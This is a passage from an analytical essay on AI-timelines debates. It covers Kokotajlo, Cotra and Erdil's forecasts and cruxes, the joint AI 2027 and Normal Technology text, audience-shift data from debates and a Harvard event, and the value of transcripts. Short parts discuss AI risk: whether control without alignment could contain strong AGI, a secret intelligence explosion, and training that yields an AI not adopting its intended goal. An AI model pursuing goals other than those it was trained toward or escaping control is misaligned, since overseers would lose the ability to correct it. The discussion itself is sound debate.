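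In 2023 a company could still train a much larger model just by spending more on chips that already existed. Cotra expected this to become much harder within three or four years, once a training run cost tens of billions of dollars, and she gave a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers by then. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Cotra remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% is a single bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. (In odds it is a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits.)

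They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Cotra and Erdil thought Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, he said, nobody halves the slope when projecting the steady growth of computing power. He had applied the law to his own imagined scenario. He could easily picture such AI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and said 2027.

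Erdil's disagreement came instead from doubts about the models themselves. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. If he fully accepted models of this type, he would roughly share Cotra's forecast. If they were badly wrong, he saw no other clear route to such AI and expected it to take far longer. He couldn't say what the models had missed, but he thought they plausibly had missed something, and he distrusted arguments for wild conclusions in general. The reply was that this distrust is a poor guide to the truth compared with building models and debating them, and that it wasn't clear how to make progress on a disagreement like this. The conversation then moved on, although the 50% seems to explain most of the difference between Erdil's forecast and Cotra's. FRI had suggested a similar difference in standards of evidence in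 its study earlier that year.

### The crux they agreed on

The crux that all three endorsed at the end was how well an AI can transfer what it has learned to situations very unlike its training. Cotra borrowed Yudkowsky's example of people, who evolved to hunt on the savannah and now run companies. Someone proposed a test in which developers train an AI on platform games, adventure games and visual novels and then show it a first-person shooter. Erdil said that if the AI played decently after an hour's practice, he would move a long way towards shorter timelines. Cotra would move towards Kokotajlo's timelines. Kokotajlo didn't consider the test a crux for himself.

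But neither Erdil nor Cotra expected transfer to improve enormously in the next few years. They disagreed about what AI could do without it. Cotra expected AI engineers that would be excellent at the work their developers had trained them for and bad at learning anything else. She compared them to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. She thought such engineers could still greatly speed up AI research, while Erdil expected their odd weaknesses to keep getting in the way.

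Kokotajlo then wrote a six-stage scenario ending in superintelligence in late 2026. Each participant estimated the chance of "AGI by 2027" supposing that events had followed the scenario up to each stage:

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model that can operate a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
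| 3. A model that plays some games decently on the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. AI assistants that double researchers' productivity (mid-2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI that does its developer's research by itself (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence (late 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Up to the fourth stage, the three would respond to events in much the same way. Kokotajlo's odds would rise by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. They would still disagree because they started with different odds, and the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities would widen from 44 percentage points to 60.

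Erdil's estimate jumped at the fifth stage because of the wording. Kokotajlo had written that the AI was "basically doing all the work by itself", and Erdil took this to mean running the entire company. He said that if it did only the research, he might raise his estimate a little or not at all. Nobody had objected to the phrase when reading it, but the estimates revealed a large disagreement about what it meant.

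Over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a crux that fits Sabien's description of a double crux much better than transfer does. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine learning experiments. He thought that within four years AI could probably replace the engineers he would need to carry out most of them, while Erdil thought it probably couldn't within 15. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment under Habryka's post that Erdil would move towards his position if it happened within four years, and that he would move towards Erdil's if it didn't. The four years end in late 2027.

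### What moved them afterwards

None of the three announced a new median at the end of the conversation. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, compared the dialogue with what had happened since. Erdil had described a typical future in which AI companies might each earn about $30 billion a year after ten years. Greenblatt calculated that OpenAI was on course to reach that level after about three. Erdil replied that he found the point about revenue particularly salient, and he shortened his median from 40 years to 30. He stopped at 30 because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected.

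Cotra said her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. She had helped to fund a set of such tests and had expected agents to need two or three years to master them, but they were on course to do it in 12 to 18 months. She also said that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and others who worked with AI agents every day. But she had expected to have an assistant by then that could book flights and restaurants, and she didn't have one. She said she would have shared Kokotajlo's timelines if that assistant had arrived as well as the faster progress on benchmarks. Kokotajlo didn't find its absence very informative, because he had long expected useful assistants to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence.

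In April, Erdil (2025) shortened his median again in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, to about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance of it within ten. He estimated that people worldwide earn around $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000. He reached a similar date using hardware prices. On current trends, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power he attributes to all human brains together in 20 years.

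Erdil named three cruxes in that essay: whether any real trend points to very short timelines, whether AI could greatly speed up its own research without many more chips and much more data, and how much computing power AI agents will need. Transfer, the crux of 2023, was neither on this list nor among the reasons Cotra gave for changing her mind.

In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research and development that year. Her median forecast for the best model at the end of the year was a METR time horizon of 24 hours, meaning it would complete half the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The best model at the time had a horizon of 5 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR, raised her guess to more than 100 hours in Planned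 Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She kept the 10% estimate, which other forecasters had told her seemed a bit high, because it felt about right again after the new result.

Kokotajlo's forecasts first went up and then down. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. His recent forecasts, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), are for an "automated coder", AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

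| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Stated reason for any change | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | 2027 for 99% of remote jobs | | |
| Kokotajlo, early 2025 | 2027 for AGI | Agents improved faster than expected, but large new models came more slowly | New AI systems |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | 2030 for strong AGI, up from 2028 in April | Events, and improvements to his team's forecasting model | Events and analysis |
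| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 for an automated coder, down from late 2029 | Evidence from the previous three months | New evidence |
| Cotra, 2023 | About 2036 for 99% of remote jobs | | |
| Cotra, early 2025 | "Substantially shorter" | Agents improved twice as fast as expected; deference to people who use them | New AI systems, and other people's judgement |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Horizon of over 100 hours by December, up from 24 | METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 | Measurement |
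| Erdil, 2023 | About 2063 for 99% of remote jobs | | |
| Erdil, early 2025 | 30 years for remote jobs | AI companies' revenue, which Greenblatt had pointed out | Data |
| Erdil, April 2025 | About 20 years for remote work | Revenue and hardware trends, as reasons for the figure | Data and analysis |

The forecasts in the table are for different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable. A forecaster's median can vary by years depending on the question. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median in 2025 for US economic growth above 5% was between 2055 and 2060. News reports about changes to Kokotajlo's forecasts were so inaccurate that his group, the AI Futures Project, published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

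Still, the range has narrowed from about 36 years to fewer than 20, mostly because Erdil changed his forecast. No one credited an argument that another participant had made in 2023. The clearest change due to argument came before the dialogue, when Cotra took Davidson's model into account. The written record did help in one respect, because Erdil had described his median future in enough detail for Greenblatt to show him that events were moving faster than he had described.

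The participants were worse at predicting their own reactions. In 2023 Kokotajlo said that if events reached the fourth stage of his scenario, he would be 90% confident of AGI by 2027. He later judged that they had roughly reached that stage, a few months late. But in April 2026 his median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028, which implies less than 50% confidence in AGI by 2027. The delay explains some of the difference, and he had said in 2023 that he was not confident in his answers.

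### The joint text of 2025

*AI 2027* describes a world in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In the month it came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At first the two sides answered each other separately. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe through control, without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why it was hard to find a "middle ground".

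The joint text grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, looked there for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a draft based on his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Kapoor and colleagues published it in Asterisk Magazine on 12 November.

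The opponents' agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal a little earlier |
| 2 | Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether developers can build it in a laboratory or would need long feedback from real use |
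| 3 | AI will probably match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | How much this reveals about replacing workers |
| 4 | In 2029 AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | How soon after that it will arrive |
| 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
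| 6 | Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could contain strong AGI |
| 7 | Today's AIs should not control critical systems | Whether people might safely hand over such decisions later |
| 8–10 | Independent audits, more expertise in government and the spread of AI through the economy are good | Nothing specific |
| 11 | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether an intelligence explosion is likely at all |

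The two sides in the fourth row disagree widely. The *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years.

The first two points come close to what Sabien counts as a successful double crux, because both sides accept the same if-then statements. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. The *AI 2027* authors agree that until it arrives, AI will mostly behave as the essay describes. Neither side conceded much, since the definition almost guarantees that strong AGI would be extraordinary. The agreement also gives no early warning of which view is right, and governments will need to choose between them before the crux is settled.

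Kapoor and colleagues recognised this problem. They wrote that someone should develop metrics to distinguish the two futures in advance and said they were working on some together, but they named none. One reader asked in the comments what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered elsewhere, writing that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* also reports that Narayanan said he would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That is a usable test with a date, and Cotra had been watching for the same product. But it can only count against Narayanan's side, because the *AI 2027* team has said it wouldn't be surprised if AI still couldn't book a flight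 in 2029.

Readers commented warmly on the joint text, and one thanked both sides for removing the excuse that disagreement among experts justifies abandoning caution. An obvious objection is that the shared policies conceal the main dispute. Both sides oppose a secret intelligence explosion, but they don't say whether a government should permit an open one. They also want audits but don't say what an auditor should be able to stop. A minister who accepted all eleven points would still not know whether to slow down the leading companies, and the answer depends heavily on which side is right about strong AGI.

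The authors' best reply is that they stated the dispute openly, point by point, and that measures such as transparency are worth having on either view. That is fair, and the list is a good guide to what a government could do at once without offending either camp. But it offers little help with the more drastic decisions that *AI 2027* was meant to warn about.

### A transcript and a signed list

The joint text is much shorter than the dialogue and safer to quote, because everyone had approved the wording. It also avoids the kind of confusion that produced Erdil's 95%, since both sides had to define strong AGI before they could agree about it. But readers can't see what either side conceded while drafting it, or whether anyone changed their mind. Between April and November 2025, the *AI 2027* team's median forecasts moved two to four years later, and the team attributed the change to events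 and a better forecasting model, not to Narayanan and Kapoor.

Readers of the dialogue can see how each forecaster weighed the other's reasons and can check the probabilities each gave. They also have to read a discussion of whether GPT-4 can play tic-tac-toe. Kokotajlo has since run the scenario exercise several times with other people. Participants told him that discussing the scenarios was less valuable than having to write out their own median future, so in later sessions they mostly wrote.

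## How far dialogues move readers and audiences

Far more people read or watch these dialogues than take part in them, so an exchange that changes neither speaker's mind could still change the audience's views. Very few people have measured this effect. Apart from the 2011 vote at Jane Street, the main before-and-after figures come from a survey of 35 readers, an evening event at Harvard and a public debate in Toronto. In those three cases, average opinion moved by about a tenth of the scale or less, and none of the results can show which side was right.

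### Thirty-five readers of a transcript

When MIRI published the log in which Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed takeoff speeds, a reader posted a survey in the comments. The 35 respondents rated their views before and after reading on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). The mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. A median of 7 means at least 18 of the 35 finished at 7 or above, but the overall mean was only 6.06, so the other 17 averaged about 5 at most. Readers moved towards Yudkowsky on average, but many still disagreed with each other. The survey was also at the bottom of a long page, so most people probably gave both answers after reading and had to recall their earlier views. One respondent wondered how the results were affected by surveying only people who had finished the third log in a series and gone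 on to the comments.

One reader in the thread had expected the average to stay the same or move slightly towards Christiano. Another asked why anyone would expect that, when Christiano had made almost no arguments and Yudkowsky had made many. By the time Christiano joined the chat, the two were describing their beliefs in order to find a bet, not explaining their reasons for them. If this is right, the survey mostly measured how people respond to reading one side's case.

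A third reader wasn't surprised, because people predictably move towards a thesis after reading a book that argues for it. This breaks the rule of conservation of expected evidence, because readers should already have allowed for the arguments they expected. One commenter worked out how the rule should have changed their own beliefs. The log contained some new arguments that were at least slightly compelling, which would have made Yudkowsky's picture of AI seem more plausible. But the commenter had expected a stronger case from him, so their overall belief should have moved towards Christiano's view.

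Other respondents didn't move. One found the text "incredibly confusing" and couldn't say what Yudkowsky's model was or how it differed from Christiano's. Another thought Yudkowsky kept avoiding bets and making his theory impossible to refute, but had expected this and so changed little. A third got a much better sense of Yudkowsky's perspective, but thought that careful reading of his 2013 report would have given them much of it earlier. A scale from agreeing with Yudkowsky to agreeing with Christiano can't distinguish this gain in understanding from a gain in agreement.

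### An evening at Harvard

The most careful measurement of how far a dialogue moves its audience comes from a book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who moderated the first of the MIRI conversations and is now MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

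*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey that attendees took on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both times.

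The mean estimate among the 89 people rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which was the smallest rise possible because people answered in ranges, and the range above the one centred on 50% is centred on 70%. If the 29 had each moved up 20 points and the 6 had each moved down 20, the mean would have risen by about 5 points (23 × 20 ÷ 89), close to the actual rise of 6.4.

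The shifts depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Rose | Same | Fell | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all before that day. The totals imply that this person's estimate also rose.)

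Under the rule about expected evidence, this is the pattern one would hope for, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whose minds had just changed may have been more likely to say they had known little beforehand.

Before the event, people who had heard a great deal gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard a little. Yet if hearing the case for an hour adds 12 points and the effect lasts, people who have heard it many times should start out more worried than newcomers. The effect may wear off, or those who have heard the case many times may also have heard good replies. Newcomers who choose to attend an event about a book with that title may also be unusually worried already. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

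Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to engage with some of the objections, such as the idea that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. This is little more than a guess, since only two people shifted their views and their expertise was self-reported.

Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people with little prior familiarity. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they had genuinely updated. But one would equally expect this from an audience that had listened to a fluent speaker. An hour is also little time to become surer about a question that specialists have argued over for nearly two decades.

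Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, analysed the results themselves. Kestin put counterarguments to Soares that he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety, which made the event more balanced than a lecture. But he didn't argue a case of his own, and nobody there was trying to lower the audience's estimates. The paper acknowledges several other weaknesses. Attendees may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after the talk, even anonymously, and they had chosen to come. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with the same wording.

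### The Munk Debate of 2023

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a ticketed public series, held a debate in Toronto on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, spoke in favour. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against. The audience votes before and after a Munk debate, and the side that gains support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

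Munk Debates' official page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives the result as a 3% swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Karl von Wendt, a writer who sided with Bengio and Tegmark and called himself "heavily biased", gave the fullest account of the vote in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). He reported that 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 33% opposed it. A commenter under his post copied the official final tally of 64% to 36%. The video of the debate instead ends with 61% to 39%, and *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives the winners' gain as 4%.

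These figures differ by about as much as the swing itself. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for final votes by email. Von Wendt didn't know how many people replied. If those who replied were slightly more sceptical than those who didn't, the result could have appeared without anybody changing their mind. A show of hands among the people seated behind the stage looked to him almost like a tie, so he thought the true shift might have been larger than the official one.

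The 3% change in the audience vote reported by Munk Debates (2023) is a net figure, so it doesn't show that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, as the notice stated. If the same 100 people voted both times, three supporters of the motion might have switched sides, or 20 might have switched while 17 opponents went the other way. The totals are compatible with anything from 3 to 69 of them changing sides. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were open to changing their minds, but the published figures don't show how many did.

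### Why the less popular side tends to gain

The scoring also favours the side that starts with fewer supporters. If each team in Toronto had won over 9% of the other's supporters, the motion would have lost about 6 points (9% of 67) and gained about 3 (9% of 33), finishing at 64%, which was the official result. So LeCun and Mitchell could have won even if both teams were equally persuasive, just because Bengio and Tegmark had more supporters to lose.

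Records from Intelligence Squared US, a debate series with similar voting, show how common this is. *Winning a Debate* analysed 88 of its debates and found seven in which at least 60% of the audience supported the motion at the start. The opponents won six of them. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the supporters of the motion persuaded 44% of their opponents to switch, lost 26% of their own side, and won more of the undecided voters. They still lost the debate, because they had begun with 57% of the audience against 25%, and 26% of their side was more people than 44% of the other. Six of the 88 debates would have had a different winner if the organisers had counted the proportion of each camp that switched.

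Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, looked at 119 debates in the same series. The average shift towards the winner was 10.3 percentage points. Science and technology debates had the highest median shift, 15.3 points, and were the ones where initially popular positions were most likely to lose ground. By that standard, a popular position on AI that lost only 3 points held up rather well, although Drutman counted only decided voters and the Toronto audience may have been different.

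Hanson had noticed the same tendency years earlier. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, he looked at data from 27 debates and found that the initially less popular side almost always gained. He guessed that people find a view more plausible after hearing half of a long, prominent discussion devoted to it, and concluded that anyone whose side is ahead should avoid debating the other. If he is right, a debate helps an unpopular position whether or not it is any good. A reader of one of his posts pointed out that a series of such debates could lead an audience further and further from the truth.

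Some people who do well under this system distrust it. Bryan Caplan won a debate on immigration and then, in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, called the voting method "deeply flawed". Someone who defends a position that nobody held at the start can't lose. Caplan also thought the best way to gain votes was to use arguments that were new to the audience and instantly sounded good. Von Wendt similarly suspected that Mitchell had an advantage in Toronto because she could appeal to the familiar idea that people have always been afraid of new technology, while Bengio and Tegmark had to explain unfamiliar ideas from the beginning. The Soho Forum, a debate series in New York, counts only people who vote both times, but Epstein accepts in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that voters can still game the system, for example by voting "undecided" first and then for the side they had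 favoured all along.

Drutman reads the same kind of data more hopefully. He thinks the swings show that arguments matter when both sides get a fair hearing. The series' founder, Robert Rosenkranz, told him that people who had voted the same way twice often said they were surprised to find the other side's arguments intellectually respectable. A before-and-after vote doesn't measure that benefit.

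### Conversations fitted to one person

Much larger experiments have tested arguments addressed to a single listener. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who believed none described another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Each person then had a short chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to lower the person's confidence using facts and evidence about that belief.

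Among the 955 people in the final sample, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. The results did not differ significantly between participants who were told they were talking to an AI and those who were told they were talking to an expert. Giving the model a more human style made no significant difference either. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts lowered people's confidence. They add that a human expert with the same facts should do equally well, but that few people could produce so much relevant information on demand.

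Some of the fall in confidence may not be due to the debunking conversation. Everyone in the sample had that conversation, so there was no comparison group that chatted about something else. The researchers also left out people whose initial confidence was below 50. If they had asked the remaining people again without any conversation, some who had happened to give a high number the first time would have given a lower one. But this can't easily explain why confidence in conspiracy theories fell twice as much as confidence in the other beliefs. Boissin and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by some of the same researchers in which the reduction lasted.

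GPT-4o could start from what one person had just written, whereas a debater on a stage has to guess what will persuade several hundred strangers. Double crux also starts from the participants' own reasons. A dialogue about AI would probably move a listener further if it began with the listener's reasons.

It is much less clear that the method would work on people who disagree about alignment. People who believe the Moon landings were faked usually rely on specific claims, such as ones about shadows in a photograph, that someone else has already checked. The model could supply facts the person didn't know, whereas Ruth and Omar have read the same papers. When participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study exchanged reasons for eight weeks, the sceptics hardly changed their minds, and a lack of information seems unlikely to be the reason. The table from Harvard also suggests that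 explanations have less effect on people who have heard them before. Experts who argue in public also have reputations to protect, unlike someone typing anonymously to a chatbot.

### What a shift in opinion is evidence of

Another advantage of the conspiracy experiments is that the researchers knew which direction of change was correct, because they had chosen beliefs that the evidence contradicts. If an audience becomes more or less worried about AI, nobody can yet check whether it moved towards the truth.

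A shift in the audience's views could still be weak evidence. It supports a claim to the extent that it was more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a good speaker who argues that AI will cause a catastrophe raises the audience's estimate on 80% of evenings if the claim is true, because true claims are a little easier to defend, and on 70% if it is false. The ratio is 0.8 to 0.7, so an observer who began at 50% and hears that the audience's estimate rose should go to about 53%. If she thinks speaking skill matters far more than truth, the two percentages will be closer and she should hardly move.

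The arguments in the transcript and at Harvard were one-sided, which also made a shift likely regardless of who is right, as did the scoring in Toronto. Even someone who trusts the audience's judgement would have to subtract these effects before treating a shift as evidence of who is right, and nobody knows how large they are.

Listeners can also move for reasons that don't reflect who argued better. One of von Wendt's commenters thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points in Toronto but still moved towards Bengio, because they already knew and agreed with LeCun and Mitchell's points. The commenter correctly followed the rule about expected evidence. In a vote, this shift would have counted as a success for Bengio and Tegmark, but it would have been a mistake to read it as a verdict on the arguments.

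An audience can't settle the dispute for the participants either. If everyone who listened to Ruth and Omar ended up agreeing with Ruth, Omar would learn that she is persuasive, but he would still have no observation that settles their crux.

Researchers could adapt the conspiracy experiments to measure how much of a shift comes from persuasion alone. They could randomly assign people who are undecided about AI risk to talk to a model set up to argue either for or against alarm, then ask for their views again a month later. If both groups moved equally far in opposite directions, the direction of a person's shift would show only which model they had talked to.

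## Transcripts compared with standalone essays

The audiences in Toronto and at Harvard heard an argument once, in an evening, but most people who want to understand the dispute over alignment have to read about it, and much of what they find is transcripts. A standalone essay, which readers can understand without having followed an earlier exchange, should probably serve most of them better. But the essays that followed the MIRI conversations were also rambling, by their authors' account. The transcripts also contain concessions and unanswered questions that an essayist would have had little reason to include.

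### The case for essays

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) makes the general argument, though it is not about transcripts. It compares badly explained research to technical debt, the later trouble caused by software written in a hurry. Understanding an idea takes work, which the paper calls interpretive labor, and if the author doesn't do that work once, every reader has to do it separately. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total.

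The work of understanding grows quickly when every researcher in a group needs to understand all the others. Ten researchers can explain their ideas in ten essays, but each has to understand the other nine, which makes 90 explanations to absorb. With 20 researchers there are 380. Olah and Carter think that people cope by specialising, and that the field fragments.

Someone reading at 250 words a minute would need about 13 hours for the MIRI conversations. If a good writer could spend 300 hours turning them into an essay that takes an hour and a quarter to read, each reader would save about 12 hours. After 25 readers, the total time saved would equal the time spent writing.

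That calculation assumes that people would learn as much from the essay. They might well learn more, because speakers state their ideas in the order they think of them. In the Shah and Yudkowsky log, Yudkowsky said that developers could not make an AI build safe nanomachines by labelling its bad designs and training it on the labels. Shah couldn't work out what one of Yudkowsky's sentences meant. Over the next few messages, Yudkowsky named four obstacles that an essayist would have listed at the start: the first bad design would kill the people doing the labelling, there might be no good designs to reward, people couldn't tell the good designs from the bad, and a system trained towards a goal need not adopt that goal.

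Speakers also leave out what they both know. Shah's first guess at Yudkowsky's meaning was "Nearest unblocked strategy?", and neither man explained the phrase, which refers to the worry that an AI blocked from one harmful plan will choose the most similar plan still open to it. A reader who kept notes on a wiki page, also called *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, complained that Ngo seldom stated his own opinions in his second log with Yudkowsky, so the reader couldn't see why he was asking his questions. The reader found this log "frustrating to read", partly because too much of it was about how people ought to reason and too little was about AI.

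Conversations also contain dead ends, such as Shah and Yudkowsky's misunderstanding about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A reader has to follow such a passage to the end before finding out that it can be ignored.

The same wiki reader also struggled to interpret another text in the series, in which Ngo set out why he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. "What even is the case here?" the reader wondered, and went back over it several times. In the argument the reader eventually pieced together, AI will take over more and more narrow tasks, while general intelligence will take longer to achieve because learning from the real world is slow. In the meantime, narrow systems will misbehave in ways that alarm governments. The United States and China will then halt AI development outside a joint project, which takes about as much competence as banning chemical weapons. The reader still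 wasn't sure that this was what Ngo meant, and anyone else confused by the text would have had to do the same work.

However, that text was mainly a document Ngo had written, with other people's responses, rather than a chat. Its fault was that Ngo didn't state his conclusion and then support it. A moderator can also fix some of this during a conversation. The wiki reader thought Soares had raised the main cruxes, and wished he had kept the others to them more strictly.

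People in the field knew about this problem before the conversations began. Raemon, in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a 2020 reference page on the Alignment Forum, quoted Olah's essay and wrote that a good intellectual pipeline has to make ideas easier for newcomers to learn. A later essay, which urged alignment researchers to examine the assumptions behind their plans, cited the MIRI conversations as a prominent attempt to do so. Its writer admitted to not having read all of them, and worried that newcomers who had to search LessWrong comments for the best arguments might turn to machine learning journals instead, where people seldom discuss these questions.

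### The case for transcripts

According to its index to the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, MIRI left the logs raw to give "a relatively unfiltered snapshot" of the debates. Raw logs help readers judge the participants as well as their conclusions. When Yudkowsky conceded a point to Christiano over the Atari program, readers could see both the original claim and the correction three weeks later. If he had written an essay at the end of November instead, he would probably have left out the episode.

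Transcripts also show which questions went unanswered, such as Shah's about how much Yudkowsky's overall view depended on one argument. Readers of an essay by Yudkowsky would not have known about that question.

A record also helps outsiders find mistakes. The blogger who scored the 2008 debate searched the book for an argument that Yudkowsky remembered making and didn't find it. Greenblatt could hold Erdil to a forecast from 2023 because Habryka had published it in full. Both relied on the original words, which a summary might have left out.

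Transcripts also take less work from the people whose views readers most want. Olah and Carter admit that explaining an idea well can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, and that researchers can't leave the job to less skilled people. They found that most researchers don't think explaining is worth time they could spend on new results. In a comment that MIRI reprinted in the last log, Yudkowsky told Ngo that explaining how to judge different kinds of theory would take a series of posts that he didn't "have time to write", though he did have time to talk. If a rough transcript weren't published, a polished essay might therefore never be written in its place.

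Finally, a speaker in a dialogue can respond to the other person's questions. Yudkowsky tailored his answers to Ngo's, which helped Ngo and readers who shared Ngo's doubts but made the transcript a poor guide to what Yudkowsky would have told someone else.

The two cases are mostly compatible. Olah and Carter think it is natural for young ideas to go through a messy stage, and object only when researchers stop there. On that view, MIRI was right to publish the logs, provided somebody then explained them. But explaining them is harder than explaining a theorem, which the writer at least knows is true. A writer summarising a dispute has to decide what each side means while the two sides are still arguing about it.

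### One claim in several versions

Shah tried to do this in November 2021 and remarked that conversations are much harder to summarise accurately than blog posts or papers. He sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft for his newsletter, and MIRI printed it along with their corrections. One claim in it was that people might use AI systems that are too limited to be dangerous to do better alignment research. The log gives several versions of Yudkowsky's view of this idea:

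| Version | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|
| Shared notes on his talks with Ngo | "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get" |
| Shah's draft, 6 November | Plausible but unlikely, because narrow AI will probably never do such research better than people |
| Yudkowsky's correction, the same day | Not plausible, because an AI doing work that powerful is dangerous however it does it |
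| Live chat, the same day | The idea could mean a superintelligence's textbook (deadly), help with reading papers (too weak to matter) or more tricks for interpreting neural networks (not enough) |
| Shah's proposed rewording, 8 November | AI that helps enough to make a difference is almost certainly dangerous already |

Shah had taken the word "plausible" from the notes, but he realised afterwards that something can be relatively plausible and still be a miracle. The draft also gave the wrong reason for Yudkowsky's view. A reader would have concluded that the view was about what narrow AI can do, and that a narrow system that did excellent alignment research would refute it. In the corrected version the view is about danger, so Yudkowsky could accept that such a system was excellent at the research and say that this was why it was unsafe.

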